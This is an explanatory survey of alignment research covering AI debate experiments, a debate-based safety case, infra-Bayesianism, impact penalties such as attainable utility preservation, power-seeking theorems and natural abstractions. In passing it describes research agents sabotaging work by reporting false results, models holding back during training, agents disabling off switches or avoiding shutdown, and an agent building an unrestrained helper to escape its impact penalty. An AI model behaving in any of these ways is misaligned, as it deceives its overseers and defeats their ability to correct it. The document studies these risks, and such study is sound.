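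The new rules can make things harder for an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true and rests on 1,000 subclaims, all certain, but a dishonest Bob gives each a probability of 99.9%. If the subclaims were independent, the chance that they all hold would be only 0.999^1000, or about 37%, although each estimate is off by just 0.1 percentage points. The researchers therefore assume that true claims have stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Without such an argument, an honest Alice may fail to establish a true claim, which is less dangerous than establishing a false one. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. The proof also shows that the honest side has a computationally feasible winning strategy, but not that training would find it.

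### Debate against a single adviser

In a talk called *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of New York University described the hope that every answer people rely on would rest on something a person had fully understood. Early tests by his group and others were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two studies with hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. People who knew the text wrote arguments for one right and one wrong answer, and judges who had not read all of it chose between them. Judges were no more accurate with the arguments than without them, and a second round of counterarguments made no difference. Showing judges selected quotations without arguments did improve their accuracy.

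In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues, also at New York University, allowed longer exchanges on the same kind of question. Judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations they chose to reveal. The baseline was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The team traced 46% of the errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which should become rarer with practice. In consultancies, 52% of the errors came from experts hiding the relevant evidence, which more skilled experts would presumably do more effectively.

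Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. Human judges without access to the text reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models reached 76%, compared with 48%. Accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that when judges had only a single consultant, they agreed more often with stronger consultants and were more often wrong as a result.

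In all these tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not read. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind added tasks in mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weak language models judging strong ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. It also beat the judge's unaided answer on the reading tasks, but results were mixed when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The mixed results are more worrying because debate is ultimately meant for systems that think better than people do, and hiding a text from the judge only imitates that advantage.

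*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the consultancy baseline resembles what people already do when they decide whether to accept one model's answer. Unlike the consultant, though, a real assistant is not wrong half the time. When Kenton's team let the models choose which side to argue, judges were still less often convinced of wrong answers in debate than in consultancy. *Confirmation bias* told evaluators that the model was usually right. Showing them arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but the methods it tested had no overall advantage. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge who overrules it too often does worse than one who always agrees, so always agreeing should be one of the baselines. However, a judge who always agrees would not catch a model that lies selectively, and catching such models is much of the reason for having debates.

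It is less clear how well debate works as the gap in ability grows. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested this in four games, including debate, in which weaker models oversee stronger ones. Oversight succeeded less often in all four as the gap widened. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% in the other three games.

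Results from 2026 depend heavily on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate as a source of training rewards, its original purpose. A weaker judge scored a stronger model's answer after hearing from a critic, and its labels were better than those from consultancy or from seeing the answer alone. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead had two models work together to resolve their disagreements. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones. Weak judges may find it easier to check an agreement than to judge a sophisticated argument. But cooperating models can agree on the same mistake, and neither gains by exposing the other's errors.

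In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that judges would side with whatever they already believed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' views before each debate to separate the debate's effect from their prior knowledge. Human judges corrected their mistakes, but results for language models were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The mixed results matter for training because Irving and colleagues planned to have a reward model give most verdicts, as in RLHF, and that model would have to judge better than some of the language models tested.

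### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. AISI, where Irving now works, published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) to work out what else would have to be true for debate to support one. The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it after deployment. The argument makes four claims, and each has gaps:

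- **The agent has become good at the debate game.** A model could hold back during training by never trying the strategies that training would reinforce. The sketch assumes guarantees against this that nobody can yet give.
- **An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.** Obfuscated arguments threaten this claim, as do systematic mistakes by human judges. The sketch says it is still unclear whether debate works when debaters have limited computing power.
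- **The agent will not become much less honest in use.** Continued training has to correct any drift before it does serious damage.
- **The setting can tolerate some errors.** This limits the argument to work in which a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster. Where a single act could, being honest on average is not enough, and the sketch only discusses how one might extend it.

The sketch is unusually explicit about what is missing, which makes it a better research plan than the 2018 paper. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases have drifted from practice in industries where failures can kill people. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers tend to write one afterwards to justify deployment. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, which covers both training and use. But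 the sketch starts with one danger, sabotage by a research agent, and would need a much wider search for hazards before a company could rely on it.

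## The learning-theoretic agenda and infra-Bayesianism

The safety case for debate depends on assumptions about trained systems that nobody can yet prove. In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy proposed developing the mathematics for such proofs. Her learning-theoretic agenda seeks a general theory of intelligent agents based on learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what a program can learn from data and how fast. Her status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), compares the goal to cryptography. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol is secure under certain assumptions, so engineers only have to make sure the assumptions hold. Kosoy wants a similar proof that a particular AI design is aligned. She also wants to know how quickly an agent learns, which MIRI's logical induction leaves open.

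The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler programs more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Kosoy listed five problems with it:

- No computer can run AIXI, and real agents have limited computing power.
- AIXI does best on average over many possible worlds, but nothing guarantees that it will do well in the actual one.
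- Its goals concern only what it observes. People also care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria.
- It prefers theories that give a simple account of its own observations. Physicists look for simple laws of particles and fields, which would be horribly complicated if rewritten as laws about the image on someone's retina.
- It describes ideal agents, but doesn't tell anyone how to recognise a real agent or work out what it wants.

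### When every hypothesis is wrong

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as it observes more. The usual guarantees that it will learn to act well assume that one of the hypotheses is true. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the subject, explains that no agent can treat every environment as possible. The true environment is especially likely to be missing from the list when it contains the agent itself or others like it. For example, two agents that predict each other by simulation run into the infinite regress that FairBot avoids by searching for proofs.

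Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes under the name Diffractor, proposed infra-Bayesianism as a solution in 2020. Its hypotheses can describe only part of the environment. Each hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit its description. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy traced the idea to imprecise probability theory, which mostly decision theorists and economists had used. The agent chooses the action whose worst expected value over the set is highest. Kosoy and Appel describe this as a game against Murphy, an imaginary adversary who picks the worst distribution in the set for the agent.

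Suppose a bet pays 1 if it wins and nothing otherwise. With a known 50% chance of winning, it is worth 0.5. If the agent knows only that the chance lies between 30% and 70%, Murphy sets it at 30% and the bet is worth 0.3. The opposite bet, which wins whenever the first one loses, is also worth 0.3. But the two together pay 1 whatever happens, so the pair is worth 1, not 0.6. Unlike ordinary expected values, infra-Bayesian ones don't always add up, so an agent can gain value by hedging.

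### Keeping to a plan

Learning from new evidence is harder with a set of distributions than with one, because the obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent is told only that the ball isn't yellow and must bet on red or black, winning 1 if the bet is correct.

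Before the draw, the agent should plan to bet on black, because it then wins on black or yellow, which together have a chance of exactly 2/3. If it plans to bet on red, its chance of winning could be only 1/3, since the urn might contain no yellow balls. But when the agent hears "not yellow" and updates each distribution separately, it switches to red, because the chance of red is at least 1/3, while the chance of black could be 0 if there are no black balls.

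The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by keeping two further pieces of information for each distribution: how likely it made the observation, and how much the agent would have won on average if the observation had been different. Let b be the share of black balls, anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The share of yellow balls is then 2/3 − b, and the two bets are worth:

- Black: b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3
- Red: 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which could be as low as 1/3

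The agent therefore sticks with black. Kosoy's status report notes that this rule is equivalent to an earlier one by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, expressed in different mathematics. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements this kind of planning for finite problems. Its agents are designed to maximise worst-case performance, so one would expect them to have an advantage there, and the result mainly shows that the method can work at small scale.

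### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in an open box. It puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expects her to take both. Once the boxes are filled, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, yet players who take only the closed box end up much richer.

Infra-Bayesianism lets Murphy choose the prediction. To make him predict correctly, Kosoy and Appel added an imaginary infinite reward, "Nirvana", which the agent receives whenever the prediction is wrong:

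| Agent's choice | Murphy predicts closed box only | Murphy predicts both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes only the closed box. One LessWrong commenter objected that the designers had built in this result by adding infinite rewards by hand so that the agent would ignore them. Kosoy replied that newer versions of the mathematics can rule out wrong predictions directly. She thought the important point was that an ordinary reinforcement learner, though it learns to take one box when it plays Newcomb's original game repeatedly, fails in some similar games where an infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches the best reward.

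The guarantee has an exception when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Murphy can predict that the agent would take both and leave the box empty, so his prediction is never tested. The agent then has no reason to adopt a policy of leaving the $1,000. If the predictor sometimes fills the box at random, a wrong prediction risks giving the agent the infinite reward, and the agent chooses well again. Kosoy leans towards accepting the exception, because an agent that learns has to drop a hypothesis once it sees something the hypothesis ruled out, and so can't keep following the plan based on it.

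### What the learners can guarantee

Specifying how an agent should choose doesn't show that it can learn to choose well. Kosoy first studied this for bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the outcome. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), her master's thesis, gives each arm an unknown set of distributions and lets an adversary choose from the set in each round. The player's regret is how far its total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed itself by knowing the sets from the start. For a large class of such problems, regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds, the average regret per round falls to about a tenth.

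This is a lower standard than most learning theory uses. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 30% and 70%, another always gives 0.3, and the adversary sets that probability to 70% every time. A learner that always plays the second arm has no regret, though it could have got more than twice the reward by playing the first. But the guarantee holds even if the adversary's choices follow no pattern the learner could have modelled.

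The 2023 status report listed the computational complexity of such learning as an open question. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a special case in which a learner runs in polynomial time and its regret still grows at about the square-root rate. In this case, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the chosen arm to the average outcome. A simpler version of the method, which learns more slowly, keeps a region of outcomes that it has good evidence for and picks the arm with the best worst case within that region. It enlarges the region when new averages fall outside it, so it never has to learn about things the adversary could do but doesn't. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast method that solves every instance. Kosoy and Pathak call the work "a small step"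 towards the learners that alignment needs. That seems fair, since actions in a bandit problem don't change the situation in later rounds, as they would for an agent in the real world.

Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studied learners that may give several answers at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the right answer and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Depending on the hypotheses, the fewest mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds is either roughly constant, about √N, or N. Kosoy called this a preliminary result in the search for a way to describe hypotheses that is rich enough for the real world but simple enough to compute with. Another 2025 paper, with Appel as first author, extended the regret results from bandits to a much wider class of decision problems.

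Two obstacles to a general guarantee remain. The first is traps, which are irreversible actions. If one of two buttons leads to permanent ruin and an agent can find out which only by pressing them, no learning rule can guarantee a good result. The second is games between agents. Two infra-Bayesian agents in a zero-sum game can each treat the other as Murphy, and under suitable assumptions they settle into an equilibrium, but games in which agents could gain by cooperating need further theory.

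### Physicalism and a plan for alignment

Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism in November 2021. It addresses AIXI's self-centred view of the world by describing the universe from outside, in terms of which computations it runs. The agent's goals also concern computations, including those that make up people's minds. These goals keep their meaning if the agent learns that people consist of atoms, because the same computations are still running. Christiano had pointed out that AIXI might conclude it lives in a simulation whose operators want to manipulate it, because a simulation built around its observations could be simpler to describe than its place in a vast universe. Kosoy hoped to avoid this problem too.

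Her alignment proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, uses this framework. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would:

1. Find all the agents that the universe contains.
2. Identify the user as the agent in closest two-way contact with the AI when it starts up.
3. Infer the user's goals from the program that the user amounts to.

The AI would then choose the policy that best achieves those goals on average across the hypotheses. It would consider the user only as she was before it began to influence her, so it would gain nothing by changing what she wants.

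This proposal tries to derive the model of human behaviour that assistance games take as given. This is difficult because one can describe any program as wanting to do exactly what it does. Kosoy therefore proposed a measure of agency that penalises complicated goals. Her conjecture that an ideal agent's behaviour would determine its goals almost uniquely turned out to be false as stated, though other versions might hold. In 2023 the proposal was still informal and lacked even a rigorous toy model.

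### Matolcsi's critiques

David Matolcsi, who later wrote about ARC's research, studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for three and a half months and published two critiques in 2023. His most serious objection was that an infra-Bayesian physicalist agent cannot treat any event as bad. Imagine that it can create a person who will suffer torture for a hundred years, and that a child will get an ice cream as a result. Let the torture be worth −100 and the ice cream +1. Kosoy's framework counts an experience once, however many copies of it exist. Murphy can assume that the same torture is already happening somewhere out of sight and that the ice cream is not. The worst cases are:

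- Refuse: −100 + 0 = −100
- Accept: −100 + 1 = −99

So the agent accepts. Matolcsi wrote that he would rather face an AI that killed everyone to make paperclips than one that could not conceive of anything worse than non-existence.

Kosoy had already acknowledged the problem, which she calls the monotonicity principle. She replied that it follows only if any computation might be running somewhere unseen. Physicalism includes this assumption because it makes the mathematics behave well when an agent refines its picture of the world, and she did not know whether it was necessary. Her reply defends infra-Bayesianism in general, but physicalism still needs a replacement for the assumption. She also sometimes argued that in a finite universe the agent would have better uses for its resources than creating suffering. Matolcsi answered that it might still enslave humanity to colonise space a little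 sooner. Kosoy stressed that she was suggesting research directions and did not want anyone to build a powerful AI on her first set of assumptions. Around the end of 2024 she called monotonicity "by far the biggest issue with the framework" and pointed to a possible solution, which she had so far only summarised in a short post.

Matolcsi also found the material extremely hard. Despite a background in pure mathematics, he did not claim to understand it in detail after three months, and he struggled to calculate even the simplest physicalist example. By his account, Kosoy had told him that only three people fully understood the original sequence of posts. Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* now carries a note advising newcomers to start with Brittany Gelb's "Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism" instead. Matolcsi could accept difficult mathematics, but he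 had expected it to solve more. He found many definitions and conjectures, but very few results that people could prove about infra-Bayesian agents and not about AIXI. He advised newcomers to try the underlying problems in their own way first. The bandit papers have since weakened his criticism about the lack of results, though only for simple problems.

His third doubt was whether real AI systems would resemble any ideal agent closely enough. A perfect chess player never falls for the four-move scholar's mate, and this lets us correctly predict that Garry Kasparov won't either, without studying his brain. But Matolcsi doubted that knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian decisions would have helped British generals predict Napoleon. He expected the first dangerous AI to be as much a jumble of rough habits as Napoleon was. Kosoy guesses that the theory will still give useful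 insights into real systems as approximations of the ideal. Nobody has yet tested this by using infra-Bayesianism to predict something surprising about a trained model, and until someone does, Matolcsi's doubt seems reasonable.

### The people and the open problems

Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and is doing a PhD on the same research at the Technion in Israel. She asked for money to hire a third researcher in an undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, which raised nothing on the platform where she posted it. The request lists the team as Kosoy and Appel. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the year before the request, from funders including MIRI and the British research agency ARIA. Vinayak Pathak, her co-author on the 2026 paper, also gives CORAL as his affiliation.

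The request lists three priorities. The first is a theory of how learners exploit the fact that the world is built from parts, which might also explain why deep learning works. Kosoy thinks deep learning may already embody much of the answer, but she doesn't prioritize studying it directly, partly because a breakthrough could speed up AI capabilities. The second is agents that can run programs and learn from the results, which might help them reason about traps before falling into one. The third is situations with several agents.

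In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time. A later stage of her plan is a model that people could use only in a "utopian scenario", such as a halt to capabilities research that gave them 100 years to get it working. She has repeatedly said that the agenda has more problems ready to work on than competent researchers. A LessWrong reviewer suggested that AI systems might eventually do this work, since any plan to automate alignment research needs well-defined problems.

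## Impact measures and attainable utility preservation

Kosoy's proposal requires an AI to work out what its user wants. Research on impact measures had the more modest aim of limiting the damage an agent does if its goal is wrong. An impact measure quantifies how much an agent changes the world, and designers subtract it from the agent's reward. A robot otherwise rewarded only for crossing a room quickly would then go around a vase in its path, even if nobody had told it about vases. Designers can't list everything they want a robot to leave alone, so they would rely on this general penalty instead.

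In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, proposed a formula for measuring an agent's impact. He thought it would also make advanced agents easier to correct and less inclined to protect themselves or acquire resources.

### Why the obvious penalties fail

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explained why a penalty for side effects is hard to design. It needs a comparison state and a measure of distance from that state. The agent receives its task reward minus β times the distance. With a suitable β, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, which brings a large reward, but won't break a vase to save a few steps.

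The simplest impact penalty compares the current state of the world with its state when the agent started. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a marked square, but the penalty gives it a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this, but leads to a fault called offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent keeps being penalized while the vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. A stepwise method compares only the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized once for each action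 and gains nothing by undoing it.

The distance measure can fail too. If it only checks whether the agent can still get back to the comparison state, breaking one vase already incurs the maximum penalty, and breaking 99 more costs nothing extra. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state x:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

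Here s is the current state, s′ is the comparison state and |S| is the number of possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there).

If we ignore travel time, R is 1 for every state the agent can reach. In a room with 100 vases, breaking one rules out half of all possible states, so d is 0.5. Breaking two raises d to 0.75, and breaking ten raises it to 0.999. The penalty now rises with the damage, but breaking the other 90 adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states people value, although that brings back part of the problem the penalty was supposed to avoid.

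Relative reachability with the stepwise comparison produced the desired behaviour in the team's sushi, vase and box-pushing worlds. But the exact method compares every pair of states, which is practical only in tiny worlds.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measured changes in the agent's ability to pursue goals instead. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the agent N auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

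R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

R is the task reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and "no-op" means doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The 2019 version divides by the total value of doing nothing instead of N. The designers don't need to know the correct goal, because breaking a factory's machinery, for example, interferes with most goals that involve the factory, probably including the one they should have specified.

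For a small example, take a grid of two rows and three columns. A robot starts in the top-left square, a vase stands in the top-middle square, and the robot earns 1 point for reaching the top-right square. The direct route breaks the vase, while a detour through the bottom row takes two extra steps. Let each auxiliary goal be worth 0.99ⁿ if the robot needs n steps to reach it, counting the current one. The options for the first step are:

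| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Step onto the vase | Step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the top-left square | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Be in the bottom-right square | 0.961 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Be in the bottom-middle square with the vase intact | 0.970 | 0 | 0.980 |
| Average change from doing nothing | 0 | 0.330 | 0.010 |

The penalties total about 0.34 for the direct route and 0.04 for the detour, so with λ at 1, the robot does better by taking the detour. Only one of these goals involves the vase, but many goals in a large random set would happen to give higher reward to states in which it is intact.

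If each step instead reduced a goal's value by 10%, the penalties would be 0.35 and 0.33. Most of each penalty would come from moving at all, and the robot would break the vase to get its reward sooner. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, agents that discounted the future heavily also received a substantial penalty for moving.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds with 30 random auxiliary goals. The tests covered irreversible damage to objects, harm to a person, disabling an off switch, offsetting, and interfering with events already under way. An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world got the best outcome in all five, while relative reachability did so in three. They attributed the difference to AUP's stepwise comparison and its penalty on gains in ability as well as losses, and expected relative reachability to pass all five with the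 same design choices. Five random goals were enough for AUP in the box-pushing world.

The penalty on gains stops the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that stays on can pursue almost any goal better than one that has been shut down, so preventing shutdown counts as a large change. In assistance games, by contrast, the robot accepts correction because it is uncertain what people want. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that penalising gains also discourages an agent from making improvements that people would want.

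The off-switch result also depended on planning. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and each step of delay reduces a point's value by 0.4%. Staying on forever is then worth 250 points. If the agent can disable the switch now or one step later, it can still get 249 points after waiting a step, so a one-step comparison penalizes it by only 1 point for avoiding shutdown. A version of AUP without a model of the world failed the test for this reason.

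### SafeLife

Earlier work on side effects mostly used simple grid worlds, as *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) noted. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) offered a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, often next to fragile green ones that do not affect its reward. A separate safety score measures how much it disturbs the green cells.

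Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there. SafeLife has billions of states, too many to assign each one a random reward. So the team trained a small network to compress random views of the game into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. They compared AUP with PPO, the standard algorithm used as a baseline for AssistanceZero, and with a naive penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state:

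| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO | AUP's reward relative to PPO | Naive penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Slightly higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward |

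These results are encouraging because nobody told the agent what the green cells were worth. But the naive penalty protected them better on the second and third tasks. Little changes in those tasks unless the agent acts, so penalising every change is nearly the same as penalising what the safety score measures. AUP's clearest advantage was on the last task, where the world changes even when the agent does nothing.

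Turner and colleagues scored the agents on the same levels they had trained on. AUP could still reduce side effects substantially in separate runs with a new level every episode. The researchers could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, when more goals had helped in the grid worlds. If they made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving. AUP also did nothing to prevent serious mistakes during training.

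### Objections

AUP assumes that doing nothing is safe. Wainwright and Eckersley gave the example of an agent driving a car, which might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues added that if doing nothing on a winding road leads to a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Comparing the agent's actions with "keep following the road" instead of doing nothing would solve this, but someone would have to define such a default for every task.

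Stuart Armstrong, whose early suggestions started this line of research, raised a more serious problem in 2020. AUP measures what the agent itself can do, so the agent could build a second agent that pursues the task without restraint but does not take orders from the first. If the second agent keeps the first one's abilities where they would otherwise have been, by holding it back if necessary, the penalty stays small however much the world changes. A penalty that capable agents can avoid in this way does not protect against them, which was its purpose. Designers could try to count both agents as one, but they would need to define where an agent ends, which is one of the problems that research on embedded agency left open.

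Random auxiliary goals are also a poor fit for the real world, where most of them would concern things like the positions of air molecules. An agent that can't perceive air molecules avoids this problem, but then which changes count as impact depends on what the agent can perceive. The agent also has to estimate how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal, which is hard to learn in a complicated environment.

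In 2020, Turner gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve the problem of side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, provided the agents were less capable than people. He gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner came to think that an agent with the wrong goal is dangerous mainly because it has a reason to gain power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

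In a simple example, an agent at a fork can go left to shutdown or right to a choice of three rooms, in any of which it can stay forever. If each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 0.5 on average and the best of the three rooms is worth 0.75, so the right path gives the agent more power. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 an agent that cares only about where it ends up goes right.

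The theorems generalise this count to any case where the lasting outcomes on one path include a copy of those on another. At least as many reshufflings of any reward function then favour the first path as the second. Agents that maximise their long-run average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. This result answers the objection that worries about shutdown avoidance only project human ambition onto machines.

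But the count gives every reshuffling equal weight, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. The proofs also cover only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged that trained agents are rarely optimal. They said they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, and did not know when doing so would take power from others. Their definition of power-seeking also includes actions far less drastic than taking over the world, such as going right at the fork.

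Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their result covers any decision-making procedure that designers can redirect from one outcome to another by changing its parameters, but not one that picks the same option whatever its settings. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) assumes that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received. Many such goals differ only in situations that never came up in training. If shutdown is one of these, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit forever turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it, without affecting the training results. This analysis is closer to real systems, but its conclusion still depends on the agent having learned such a goal and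 on how likely training is to produce each one.

Philosophers have questioned how much follows from the power-seeking theorems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises five challenges to using the leading theorems as support for the claim that AI poses an existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that agents tend to pursue power, but limited use for it in prediction, because often no option clearly gives an agent more power than the others. The claim is more informative about agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the ones people worry about most.

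Turner has become a sharp critic of how people used his theorems. In November 2020 he toned down the Alignment Forum's entry on impact measures, edited by Krakovna, Turner and Bloom (2020), to avoid exaggerating what the theorems imply. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that there was too little evidence that future language models would become an existential threat on their own. He blamed the thousands of hours he had misdirected into proving the theorems on the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward, which shard theory disputes. A commenter had warned him years earlier that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, and Turner later replied that ignoring this was a serious error that had made his work much less influential. He still finds the theorems interesting, but doesn't think they show what reward does to a trained network.

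### Decline and revival

Research on impact measures declined after about 2021, probably for several reasons. Turner moved to other work, and nobody had found a convincing way to extend the penalties from small games to advanced systems. Attention also shifted to language models, which have no obvious "do nothing" action during a conversation and already contain a lot of information about what people value. Krakovna and colleagues had expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable than teaching agents to avoid side effects through human feedback, but companies chose feedback.

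Impact measures have since returned as parts of larger designs. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks an agent's five rewards in strict order: deferring to people, keeping its off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects through an AUP penalty, and doing its task. The first two rewards make the agent accept shutdown, so AUP no longer has to. Nayebi reports that a version of the penalty works for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but that agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data.

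*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values and adjusts λ while the system runs, using a statistical method that keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a chosen limit. This removes the need to learn the auxiliary values and guess the right λ, two of AUP's practical difficulties. Like the safety case for debate, the guarantee is useful only where no single mistake could cause a disaster.

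## Natural abstractions

People think about temperature and wind, not about the air molecules that would feature in most of an impact measure's random goals. John Wentworth, whose critique of the field opened the debate over tractable problems, doubts that this is a quirk of human psychology. His natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts:

- The world permits compact summaries. Only a little of the information in any system matters far away from it or much later, and that information fits into something much smaller than the system.
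- Many kinds of mind, including AI systems, learn the same summaries.
- Everyday human concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature", are among them.

Wentworth's standard example is gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their motion, so an observer can soon use only the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules to predict its behavior. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he argues that this applies to a superintelligence too, since it would also start with some uncertainty. Any mind that predicts gases should therefore end up with something equivalent to temperature, but nobody has a comparable derivation for the concept of a tree.

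One part of the hypothesis can be true without the others. A turning gear has a speed and a temperature, but a mind could conceivably track only some mixture of the two. AI systems could also agree with each other on concepts that people lack.

### What the hypothesis was meant to do for alignment

*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) describes the route Wentworth favours. Researchers would learn to read an AI's internal concepts, find one that would make a good goal, and write it into the part of the AI that searches for plans. He calls this retargeting the search. It works only if the AI has a suitable concept, people can recognise it, and the AI's planning is separate enough from its goals for people to replace the goals. Wentworth at first wanted the goal to be human values. In 2022 he added corrigibility and "do what I mean" as options, and said that experiments should decide which of these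 an AI's internal concepts can express.

He also expected the theory to help interpretability. He thought that researchers who assume single neurons or directions in activation space are the units of meaning are imposing their own categories on the network. He wanted a "thermometer" for abstractions, a tool that could measure whether a network has a concept of a tree.

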